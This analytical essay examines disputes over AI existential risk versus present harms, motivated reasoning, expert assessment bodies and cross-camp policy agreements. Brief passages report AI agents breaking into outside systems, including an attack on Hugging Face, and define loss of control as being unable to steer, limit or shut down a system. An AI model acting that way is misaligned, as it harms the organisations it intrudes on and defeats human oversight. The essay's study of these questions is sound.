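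In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi gave three groups of participants five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about its immediate risks and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper's style, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be if they happened.

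Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, the *P*-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Such a narrow miss is a weak reason to discount the result. A better reason is that it did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the rating rose by 0.11 points, a difference that chance could easily explain. The third experiment wasn't an exact repeat, though, because it had no British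 participants and each person rated every outcome instead of one chosen at random.

In the third experiment, respondents rated existential risks lower than immediate ones on capability and likelihood, but about equal on impact. This suggests that the public worries more about immediate harms because it thinks they are more likely. The similar impact ratings don't show that people consider extinction no worse than biased software, because respondents can't rate extinction a million times higher on a ten-point scale, and "significant" may mean different things for different outcomes.

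Hoes and Gilardi's title makes a stronger claim than their results support. They measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, but years of news coverage might have a different effect. They measured public concern, but critics who speak of distraction are often worried about money and laws.

### Budgets and laws

The evidence on money and laws is weaker. Häggström describes a comparison of the attention and resources that work on AI ethics received before and after the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 and two open letters brought existential risk into the news. Both clearly increased over the rest of that year. Swoboda and colleagues cite the same comparison as evidence that search interest in AI ethics held steady or rose and that organisations working on it continued to receive funding. But ChatGPT had made everything about AI more prominent, so AI ethics might have gained even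 more without the alarm about extinction.

Laws and official policies are just as hard to interpret. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses, even though it came out a few months after the alarm. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so it is not evidence of American policy since then. Britain's 2023 AI safety summit concentrated on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues think this focus is natural for an international meeting because such a risk is global.

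Critics have examples too. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament, and that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for such warnings, chaired a working group on the European Union's code of practice for AI. These examples show that people who fear catastrophe have influence, but not that present harms received less attention as a result. The omission of bias and privacy from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* comes closer to showing this, though other bodies may have taken over that work.

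A better study would follow funders who support work on both present and future harms and record which applications they rejected as concern about catastrophe grew. Until someone does this, neither the claim that this concern distracts from present harms nor its denial is a safe premise for an argument about budgets.

### How values can shape beliefs about facts

Even when people avoid all these errors, their forecasts may still depend partly on their values. The psychologists Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto studied this in 2013 by asking more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching teenagers about condoms. *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, reports that participants first judged whether each policy was right or wrong regardless of its consequences, then estimated its costs and benefits.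 On all four issues, the more immoral people thought a policy was, the fewer benefits and greater costs they expected from it.

They gave similar answers about an imaginary case in which someone can push a large man in front of a runaway trolley to stop it from killing several people. People who thought this was wrong also thought the man's body was less likely to stop the trolley, and few seemed to believe that an act could be wrong and still work.

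People may condemn a policy because they expect it to fail, so this pattern alone doesn't show which belief came first. Liu and colleagues therefore also report an experiment in which participants read an essay arguing that the death penalty was right or wrong in itself, with no mention of deterrence or wrongful executions. The essays changed participants' factual beliefs as well as their moral views. Participants who turned against the death penalty after reading an essay became more likely to think that it killed innocent people and less likely to think that it prevented crime. Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’* quotes Liu and Ditto's conclusion that in moral reasoning "a clean separation of opinion and fact may be difficult to achieve".

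Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, similarly argue that people doubt a problem when they dislike the solution they associate with it. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes how they tested this. Participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, together with a proposed policy. When the policy was a carbon tax or another kind of regulation, 22% of Republicans said they believed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. The policy made no difference to Democrats. In another experiment, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent break-ins if the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

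These experiments had between 120 and 188 participants, so the difference among Republicans probably depends on a few dozen people in each group. A team including Zwaan, Nosek and Errington later tried to repeat findings from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 2009 and 2018, and succeeded for about half. This is a reason to be cautious about any single experiment from those years, though it isn't evidence against these two in particular.

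If the same processes affect beliefs about AI, they could raise or lower people's estimates of the danger. Someone who dislikes government regulation might doubt the danger because the usual remedy is a pause or a licence. Someone who thinks it is wrong to neglect today's victims might come to believe that catastrophe is unlikely. Someone who thinks it is wrong to build a superior intelligence might come to believe that it would kill us. Researchers could test whether dislike of regulation has this effect by giving everyone the same forecast and varying only the remedy. No published experiment appears to have done this for catastrophic risk.

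The nearest evidence concerns ordinary public services in Germany. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* reports two preregistered studies of motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether one likes the conclusion it supports. Citizens' attitudes to AI caused substantial motivated reasoning in all three policy areas examined, but their preferences about regulation did so only in some cases. So values and attitudes can distort how people judge evidence about AI, but we don't know how much they contribute to disagreements about extinction.

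Differences in knowledge are a rival explanation. In Field's survey of AI experts, 41% of those less familiar with the term "scalable oversight" agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI system, compared with 15% of those who knew it. The term refers to methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check themselves. Wishful thinking could produce this difference if people who find the danger unpleasant avoid reading about it, but so could ordinary ignorance.

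### Accusing the other side of wishful thinking

Both camps explain their opponents' beliefs in psychological terms. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, six speakers argued that complacency and denial were delaying safety work, in some cases because researchers found the risks unsettling. Two others attributed the fear of AI to fiction and culture, and another thought talk of existential risk reflected male anxiety about status. Only one argument in the study's list was that speculation about the future obscures present harms.

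Häggström proposes explanations of his own, which he labels as speculation. One is that AI ethicists who routinely open their talks with a joke about the *Terminator* films may have convinced themselves that the danger is silly. Another is that people who see every social problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle to make sense of a disaster that kills both. He thinks such explanations are needed because these critics rarely offer good arguments that the risk is negligible.

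That is a poor reason to attribute critics' views to bias. A critic may think that whoever predicts a catastrophe has to prove it, and so feel no need to disprove it. Even if the critic is biased, the original question remains open. A smoker who wants to believe that cigarettes are harmless is wrong because smoke damages the lungs, whatever he wants to believe. Evidence of bias is a reason to check someone's argument more carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

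### The reasons people gave in 2025 and 2026

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say the phrase in their title is a description of AI today, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to change society over decades because organisations adopt new methods slowly, and they want governments to make society more resilient instead of restricting who can have powerful AI. That prescription depends on both their prediction and their view of how governments should act when nobody knows the odds.

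Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that "AI" is largely a marketing term and that both enthusiasts and doomsayers exaggerate what the systems can do. They base this claim about capability on how the systems work, so they aren't making the mistake of inferring hype from the importance of present harms. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry, focuses its 2025 report *Artificial Power* on the power of large technology companies. More capable AI would probably make that concern stronger.

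Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including some that made consciousness part of the danger. They want attention to move from worst-case consequences to how companies and institutions build and use AI. They also make a version of the distraction argument, that speculation about catastrophe is harming the regulation of present AI. Their account of who promotes such speculation is doubtful in places. They credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk into American policymaking, but Häggström counts him among the "accelerationists", who mainly fear that too much caution will slow AI down.

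On the other side, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their main claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The claim is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, so evidence that nobody will build it soon would make their warning less urgent without refuting the claim.

| Who | Main reason given | Kind of claim | What faster AI progress would do to it |
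|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Society adopts even powerful technology slowly | Forecast | Little, unless people also adopted AI much faster |
| Bender and Hanna | The systems can't do what people say they can | Capability claim | Weaken it |
| Newport | Nobody knows how to build superintelligence | Capability claim | Weaken it, if the progress pointed to a method |
| AI Now Institute | A few companies have too much power | Value judgement and a claim about the industry | Probably strengthen it |
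| Bareis and colleagues | The case for catastrophe is poorly supported, and the talk harms regulation | Standard of evidence and a causal claim | Weaken the first part, if it supplied the missing evidence |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence would kill everyone | Causal claim | Make it more urgent |

Some people's reasons have changed. In 2016, when asked about AI causing human extinction, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, replied that people would notice and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues report that by 2023 he was describing AI as an existential risk, though he was mainly worried about malicious use. Häggström now objects to calling AI catastrophe "long-term", because forecasts that experts still measured in decades in 2021 had often fallen below ten years by 2024.

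Narayanan and Kapoor kept their policy preferences but added a new reason for them. In 2024 they argued that estimates of the probability of extinction were too unreliable to use, and in their 2025 essay they added their own forecast. Later that year they wrote an article with several members of the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has superhuman AI arriving within a few years. The two groups agreed that very strong AGI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it soon. Their dispute about how to treat AI is therefore partly about what will happen, and new evidence could narrow it.

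Etzioni went further in a later article and said in advance what should worry him. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists his warning signs, which include fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and success on limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human. The post argues that developers would have to solve some limited safety problems before anyone could use such cars and doctors in practice. If so, the signs might show AI becoming both more capable and easier to control.

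These examples are too few to show how people generally respond to progress in AI. Most of the texts also appeared before AI models broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026, and Bareis and colleagues collected their papers in September 2024. Newport wrote after the attack on Hugging Face, but his reason still holds, since an AI system can break into a company even if nobody knows how to build a superintelligent system.

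## Deciding policy when both facts and values are disputed

Legislators have to pass laws and set budgets while people still disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive and whose suffering should count for most. They can divide the work, so that experts assess the risks and officials who answer to the public rank them. They can also look for measures that people on both sides will support for different reasons.

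### Experts assess and officials decide

American agencies faced a similar problem over chemicals that might cause cancer. By the early 1980s critics were accusing regulators of distorting the science to suit their decisions, and Congress asked for advice. In response, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences' National Research Council wrote *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book after its cover.

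The committee distinguished risk assessment from risk management. In assessment, scientists ask whether a chemical can cause harm, how the harm grows with the dose and how much of it people take in, then describe the overall risk. In management, an agency decides what to do, and may also consider costs, law and politics. EPA (2015), a guidance document from the US Environmental Protection Agency, quotes the committee as assigning any "comparisons of risks associated with different regulatory strategies" to management. If AI policy were divided this way, experts would estimate how many tenants are wronged by faulty screening software and how likely a catastrophe is, and officials would decide which to deal with first.

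The agency endorsed the distinction in 1984. Its head, William Ruckelshaus, had already said that risk assessment "must be based on scientific evidence and scientific consensus only", a remark quoted in Regulation's *The Peril of Risk Assessment* (1991). The committee had been more careful. It pointed out that assessors often have to choose between assumptions when the evidence doesn't favour either. Should they count benign tumours in rats as well as malignant ones? If a large dose causes cancer in rats, will a tiny dose cause a few cancers in people, or none? The committee identified dozens of such choices and accepted that policy affects them. It wanted agencies to write guidelines for these choices in advance, so that nobody could pick an assumption to get a particular result. (Ruckelshaus himself soon compared risk data to a captured spy, who will tell you anything if you torture him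 long enough.)

The committee also advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation. It wanted to keep the two activities distinct, but thought assessors should stay in touch with the officials who would use their work. Otherwise, assessors might spend years on a question that officials didn't need answered.

### Who chooses the question

Officials may also ask the wrong question. In *Understanding Risk* (1996), another committee of the National Research Council argued that an assessment should address the right questions as well as be scientifically sound. It wanted affected people to help decide which problem to study and which outcomes to measure, rather than only have the finished assessment explained to them. Experts would then do the analysis, and everyone would discuss the results and perhaps ask for more analysis.

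Whether American coal mines became safer between 1950 and 1970 depends on the measure. Accidental deaths per ton of coal fell considerably, while deaths per miner rose slightly, because each miner was producing much more coal. Both figures were accurate, but a miner and a mine owner might disagree about which was the better measure of safety.

Rejected tenants could likewise tell an expert that measuring the rate of wrong rejections isn't enough. If landlords share their reports, one error may keep a family out of every flat in a city, so the expert should also find out how long people remain without a home.

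This remedy works less well for distant harms. People born in 2100 can't attend a hearing today as a rejected tenant can, so officials who mostly listen to those who attend may favour present harms before anyone has openly weighed them against future ones. Officials could appoint someone to speak for later generations, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give that person's arguments. The 1996 committee's approach is a good way to discover values that experts have overlooked, but officials can't use it to avoid the dispute about future people.

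### Two bodies that assess AI

International bodies now assess AI under mandates that keep them further from decisions than the Red Book's committee recommended. The governments at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one person to an advisory panel. But Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content, and they make no policy recommendations.

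The United Nations created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and are to write "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" assessments of the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Governments discuss policy in a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets for up to two days a year. The chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must also hold talks among governments to agree on "priority areas".

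By late November 2026, the panel had published at least three documents:

- a preliminary report on 1 July, which United Nations (2026) describes as initial work before a first comprehensive report in 2027;
- a brief on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which it announced on 21 September in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026);
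- a brief on how countries can build the skills and institutions to benefit from AI, which appears in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a library entry dated 20 November.

The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform the second Dialogue, in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

No comparable international body manages the risks. The talks on priority areas come closest to the ranking that the Red Book's committee left to officials, but the Dialogue can't pass laws. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has asked governments to start discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks. Until they agree on one, each government has to rank the harms for itself.

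### What remains when experts recommend nothing

Experts who make no recommendations still have to choose what to study. Bengio and colleagues describe their subject as the capabilities, "emerging risks" and safety of general-purpose AI. Suppose screening software has wrongly rejected 10,000 tenants a year for a decade. That harm falls outside their subject, however many people it hurts, because it is no longer emerging and the software may not be general-purpose AI. The 2026 edition of their report omits bias and privacy, which the previous edition covered. An official who reads only the new edition will find detailed evidence about biological weapons but no assessment of biased decisions. She may therefore give biological weapons higher priority, even though the experts have not recommended this.

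This doesn't make the report unreliable, since no group can assess everything. But the official would be wrong to treat the report's scope as a ranking.

The UN panel covers more present harms, including sexual deepfakes, chatbots that reinforce users' delusions, and dangerous mistranslations of medical advice. But the panel writes that it concentrates on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), and deciding which are most pressing involves setting priorities. In its July report, it gave child safety and the environment as examples of subjects for later briefs, but it published a brief on loss of control first because of the attack on Hugging Face. That was a reasonable choice, since governments wanted to understand the attack, but other experts might have chosen differently.

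Governments in the General Assembly also limited the panel's work to the non-military domain, so it can't assess lethal autonomous weapons, one of the dangers that Joy Buolamwini named. The panel could not have reversed that decision by finding more evidence about such weapons.

Some choices affect the assessment itself. In its September brief, the panel says people have lost control of an AI system acting on its own if they can't reliably steer it, limit it or shut it down. Whether being able to stop a system 99 times out of 100 counts as reliable depends on what the system could do the other time and how much damage people will accept. The Red Book's committee would have recognised this as a policy choice within an assessment. The panel could reduce the difficulty by reporting how often attempts to stop a system fail and letting governments decide what failure rate is acceptable.

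The line between assessment and advice isn't always clear either. In its July report, the panel calls a platform based at the United Nations "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. The panel doesn't tell governments to create one, but few readers would take the phrase as neutral.

The UN panel lists several questions it can't yet answer, explains why it excludes military AI, and notes that its members need not agree with every point. AlgorithmWatch's complaint about an illusion of neutrality would be fair if either body hid such choices. The division of labour can therefore work even if the experts aren't perfectly value-free, as long as other people can see their choices and ask someone else to study what they left out.

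### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Even a perfect assessment of the facts leaves officials with a dispute about values. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) suggest a way to act before resolving it. They borrow the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where it means that people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. They say such agreement helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. Its supporters could all reject torture even if some believed that rights came from God and others that people had invented them.

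Stix and Maas give two conditions for using such an agreement. The underlying disagreement must seem hard to resolve in the time available, and people must share a practical problem that they urgently need to deal with. The dispute about AI catastrophe plausibly meets the first condition, since eight weeks of organised discussion in 2023 barely moved either side's forecasts. The second is more open to dispute. Stix and Maas acknowledge that they already assume AI policy is urgent when they propose such agreements, and some people would deny this.

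Stix and Maas propose several areas in which researchers who worry about near-term harms could work with those who worry about long-term ones. Both groups might support rules against secretive tools that governments or companies use to steer people's opinions. The first group could support them because such tools threaten privacy and democracy now, and the second because a government might use more powerful versions to fix its own values in place forever. Stix and Maas also mention measures against disinformation, norms for publishing AI research that criminals might misuse, and limits on military AI.

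Stix and Maas base their argument for cooperation partly on history. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed defences against ballistic missiles agreed on specific goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty restricting such defences. Stix and Maas contrast this with a public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers in 2003, which they think may have reduced the field's political influence. They chose these cases to illustrate the benefits of unity, so we can't tell from them how often united experts fail or divided ones succeed.

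Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement has risks. It may break down without warning, because nobody has worked out which future questions it covers. People who agree on one policy too early may also stop talking before they discover another that both sides would have preferred. Or they may agree only on something vague, such as that developers should behave responsibly. Stix and Maas consider this the worst outcome, because people then stop examining their disagreement without gaining a useful policy. They recommend tying any agreement to specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

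### What opposed forecasters agreed on in 2025

A later attempt, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), had more specific results. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change society gradually, whereas their co-authors Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, expect much faster change. The article grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where several participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

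They still disagreed about the longer term. The article defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival was 2030 and Lifland's was 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan, by contrast, expected people to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Even so, the two sides agreed on these measures:

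- fund research on aligning AI, and on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned;
- don't let current AI systems control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres, on their own;
- require leading developers to disclose their safety measures, and have independent auditors test their systems during and after training;
- protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who study safety;
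- build up governments' expertise so that they can follow what the AI industry is doing;
- watch for companies that make rapid progress in secret.

They also thought it generally good for AI products to spread through the economy. They could agree on these points without anyone accepting a forecast halfway between 2030 and the distant future. AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, has a section on why a "middle ground" with *AI 2027* is hard to find.

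The forecast still matters for several decisions that the shared measures leave open:

| Decision | What Narayanan and Kapoor expect | What the *AI 2027* authors expect |
|---|---|---|
| How much to rely on safeguards other than alignment | Other controls will help to manage the effects of AI | Other controls will work for weaker AI but fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman |
| How to respond if companies automate AI research | Progress will probably still be limited by other things, such as a lack of real-world data | Capabilities will probably improve very rapidly |
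| How to respond when AI passes tests of research skill | High scores won't show that AI can do the job | Some of these scores are important evidence that automated research is close |
| Whether to plan for AI to take important decisions | People will still control AI and decide how to use it | It may make sense one day, after rigorous proof that the AI is safe |

Both sides also thought that AI might beat the best humans on nearly all existing tests, including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on that test with one harness in 2026 therefore did little to show which side was right. The two sides said they were working together on measurements that would show earlier which of their predicted futures was happening.

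The article doesn't settle whether present harms should come first, because none of its authors represented that view. Its measures also wouldn't necessarily help people whom AI is harming today. For example, a rule requiring OpenAI to disclose its safety tests may do nothing for a tenant rejected by a small company's screening software. To cover her case, the two sides would have to extend the audits to far less capable software that already makes decisions about people.

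### When new evidence breaks an agreement

Agreement on a measure is more secure if each side would still support it after accepting the other's forecast. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar claim when they call many of their proposals "sensible in any possible future world". "Any" is too strong, since an audit could be badly designed or cost more than it is worth. But whistleblower protections, for example, could help people expose a dangerous experiment if AI advances quickly and ordinary fraud if it doesn't.

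The voters who supported a licensing law for opposite reasons would fail this test, because decisive evidence either way would end their agreement. The first voter thought the law was worth +2 if very capable AI arrived and −10 if it didn't, and the second thought the reverse. The second would turn against the law if both became certain that such AI was coming, and the first would if both became certain that it wasn't.

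Their agreement may also rest on errors that offset each other. The first voter put the probability of very capable AI at 90% and the second at 10%. Suppose the best estimate is really 50%. Each voter, judging by their own values, should then expect the law to be worth −4. The danger in spurious unanimity is that, because they are wrong in opposite directions, they both support a law that neither would want with the better forecast. An official who hears only that both voters support the law cannot notice this, so she should ask them what they expect the law to do.

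Even a secure agreement may become less important. If developers built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, Kapoor and Narayanan might still support audits but consider them far from enough. Proof that an AI system was safe could also create disagreement, because the *AI 2027* team might want to let it make important decisions while Kapoor and Narayanan might still want people to make them.

An agreement is less likely to collapse if it sets a review date or names the evidence that would reopen it. But naming evidence helps only if the parties can recognise it when it comes. If the agreement says that "dangerous" capabilities will trigger stricter rules, the parties may only have postponed their argument about what the word means.

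### Dividing a fixed budget

People can agree on every measure in a list and still disagree about how much to spend on each. This is easiest to overlook when a measure costs the government little, such as a rule requiring companies to publish safety reports. But someone has to read the reports, and whoever does has less time to investigate biased software.

Suppose both sides vote to create an inspection agency. Its director can send a team either to the makers of screening and medical software or to the leading AI laboratories, and each visit would do as much good as the corresponding use of the grant in the earlier budget example. If a future death counts the same as a present one, a forecaster who puts the risk that AI kills everyone at 0.12% would send the team to the software makers, while one who puts it at 20% would send it to the laboratories.

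Experts can't settle the director's decision just by giving her a better estimate of the risk, because she also needs to know how much inspections reduce it and how much weight to give future deaths. Sending half of her inspectors to each place isn't neutral, since Weber's warning about middle ways applies to dividing inspectors as much as to dividing research money.

A legislature can settle the matter by voting, and its decision may be legitimate even if many members think it mistaken. It should publish the estimates and moral weights it used, so that later legislatures can tell when to revisit the decision. If it sent most inspectors to the laboratories because it put the risk at 5%, a later legislature that accepts an estimate of 0.1% will know to reconsider. If it sent them there mainly because it gave great weight to future generations, the new estimate may not be enough to change the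 decision.
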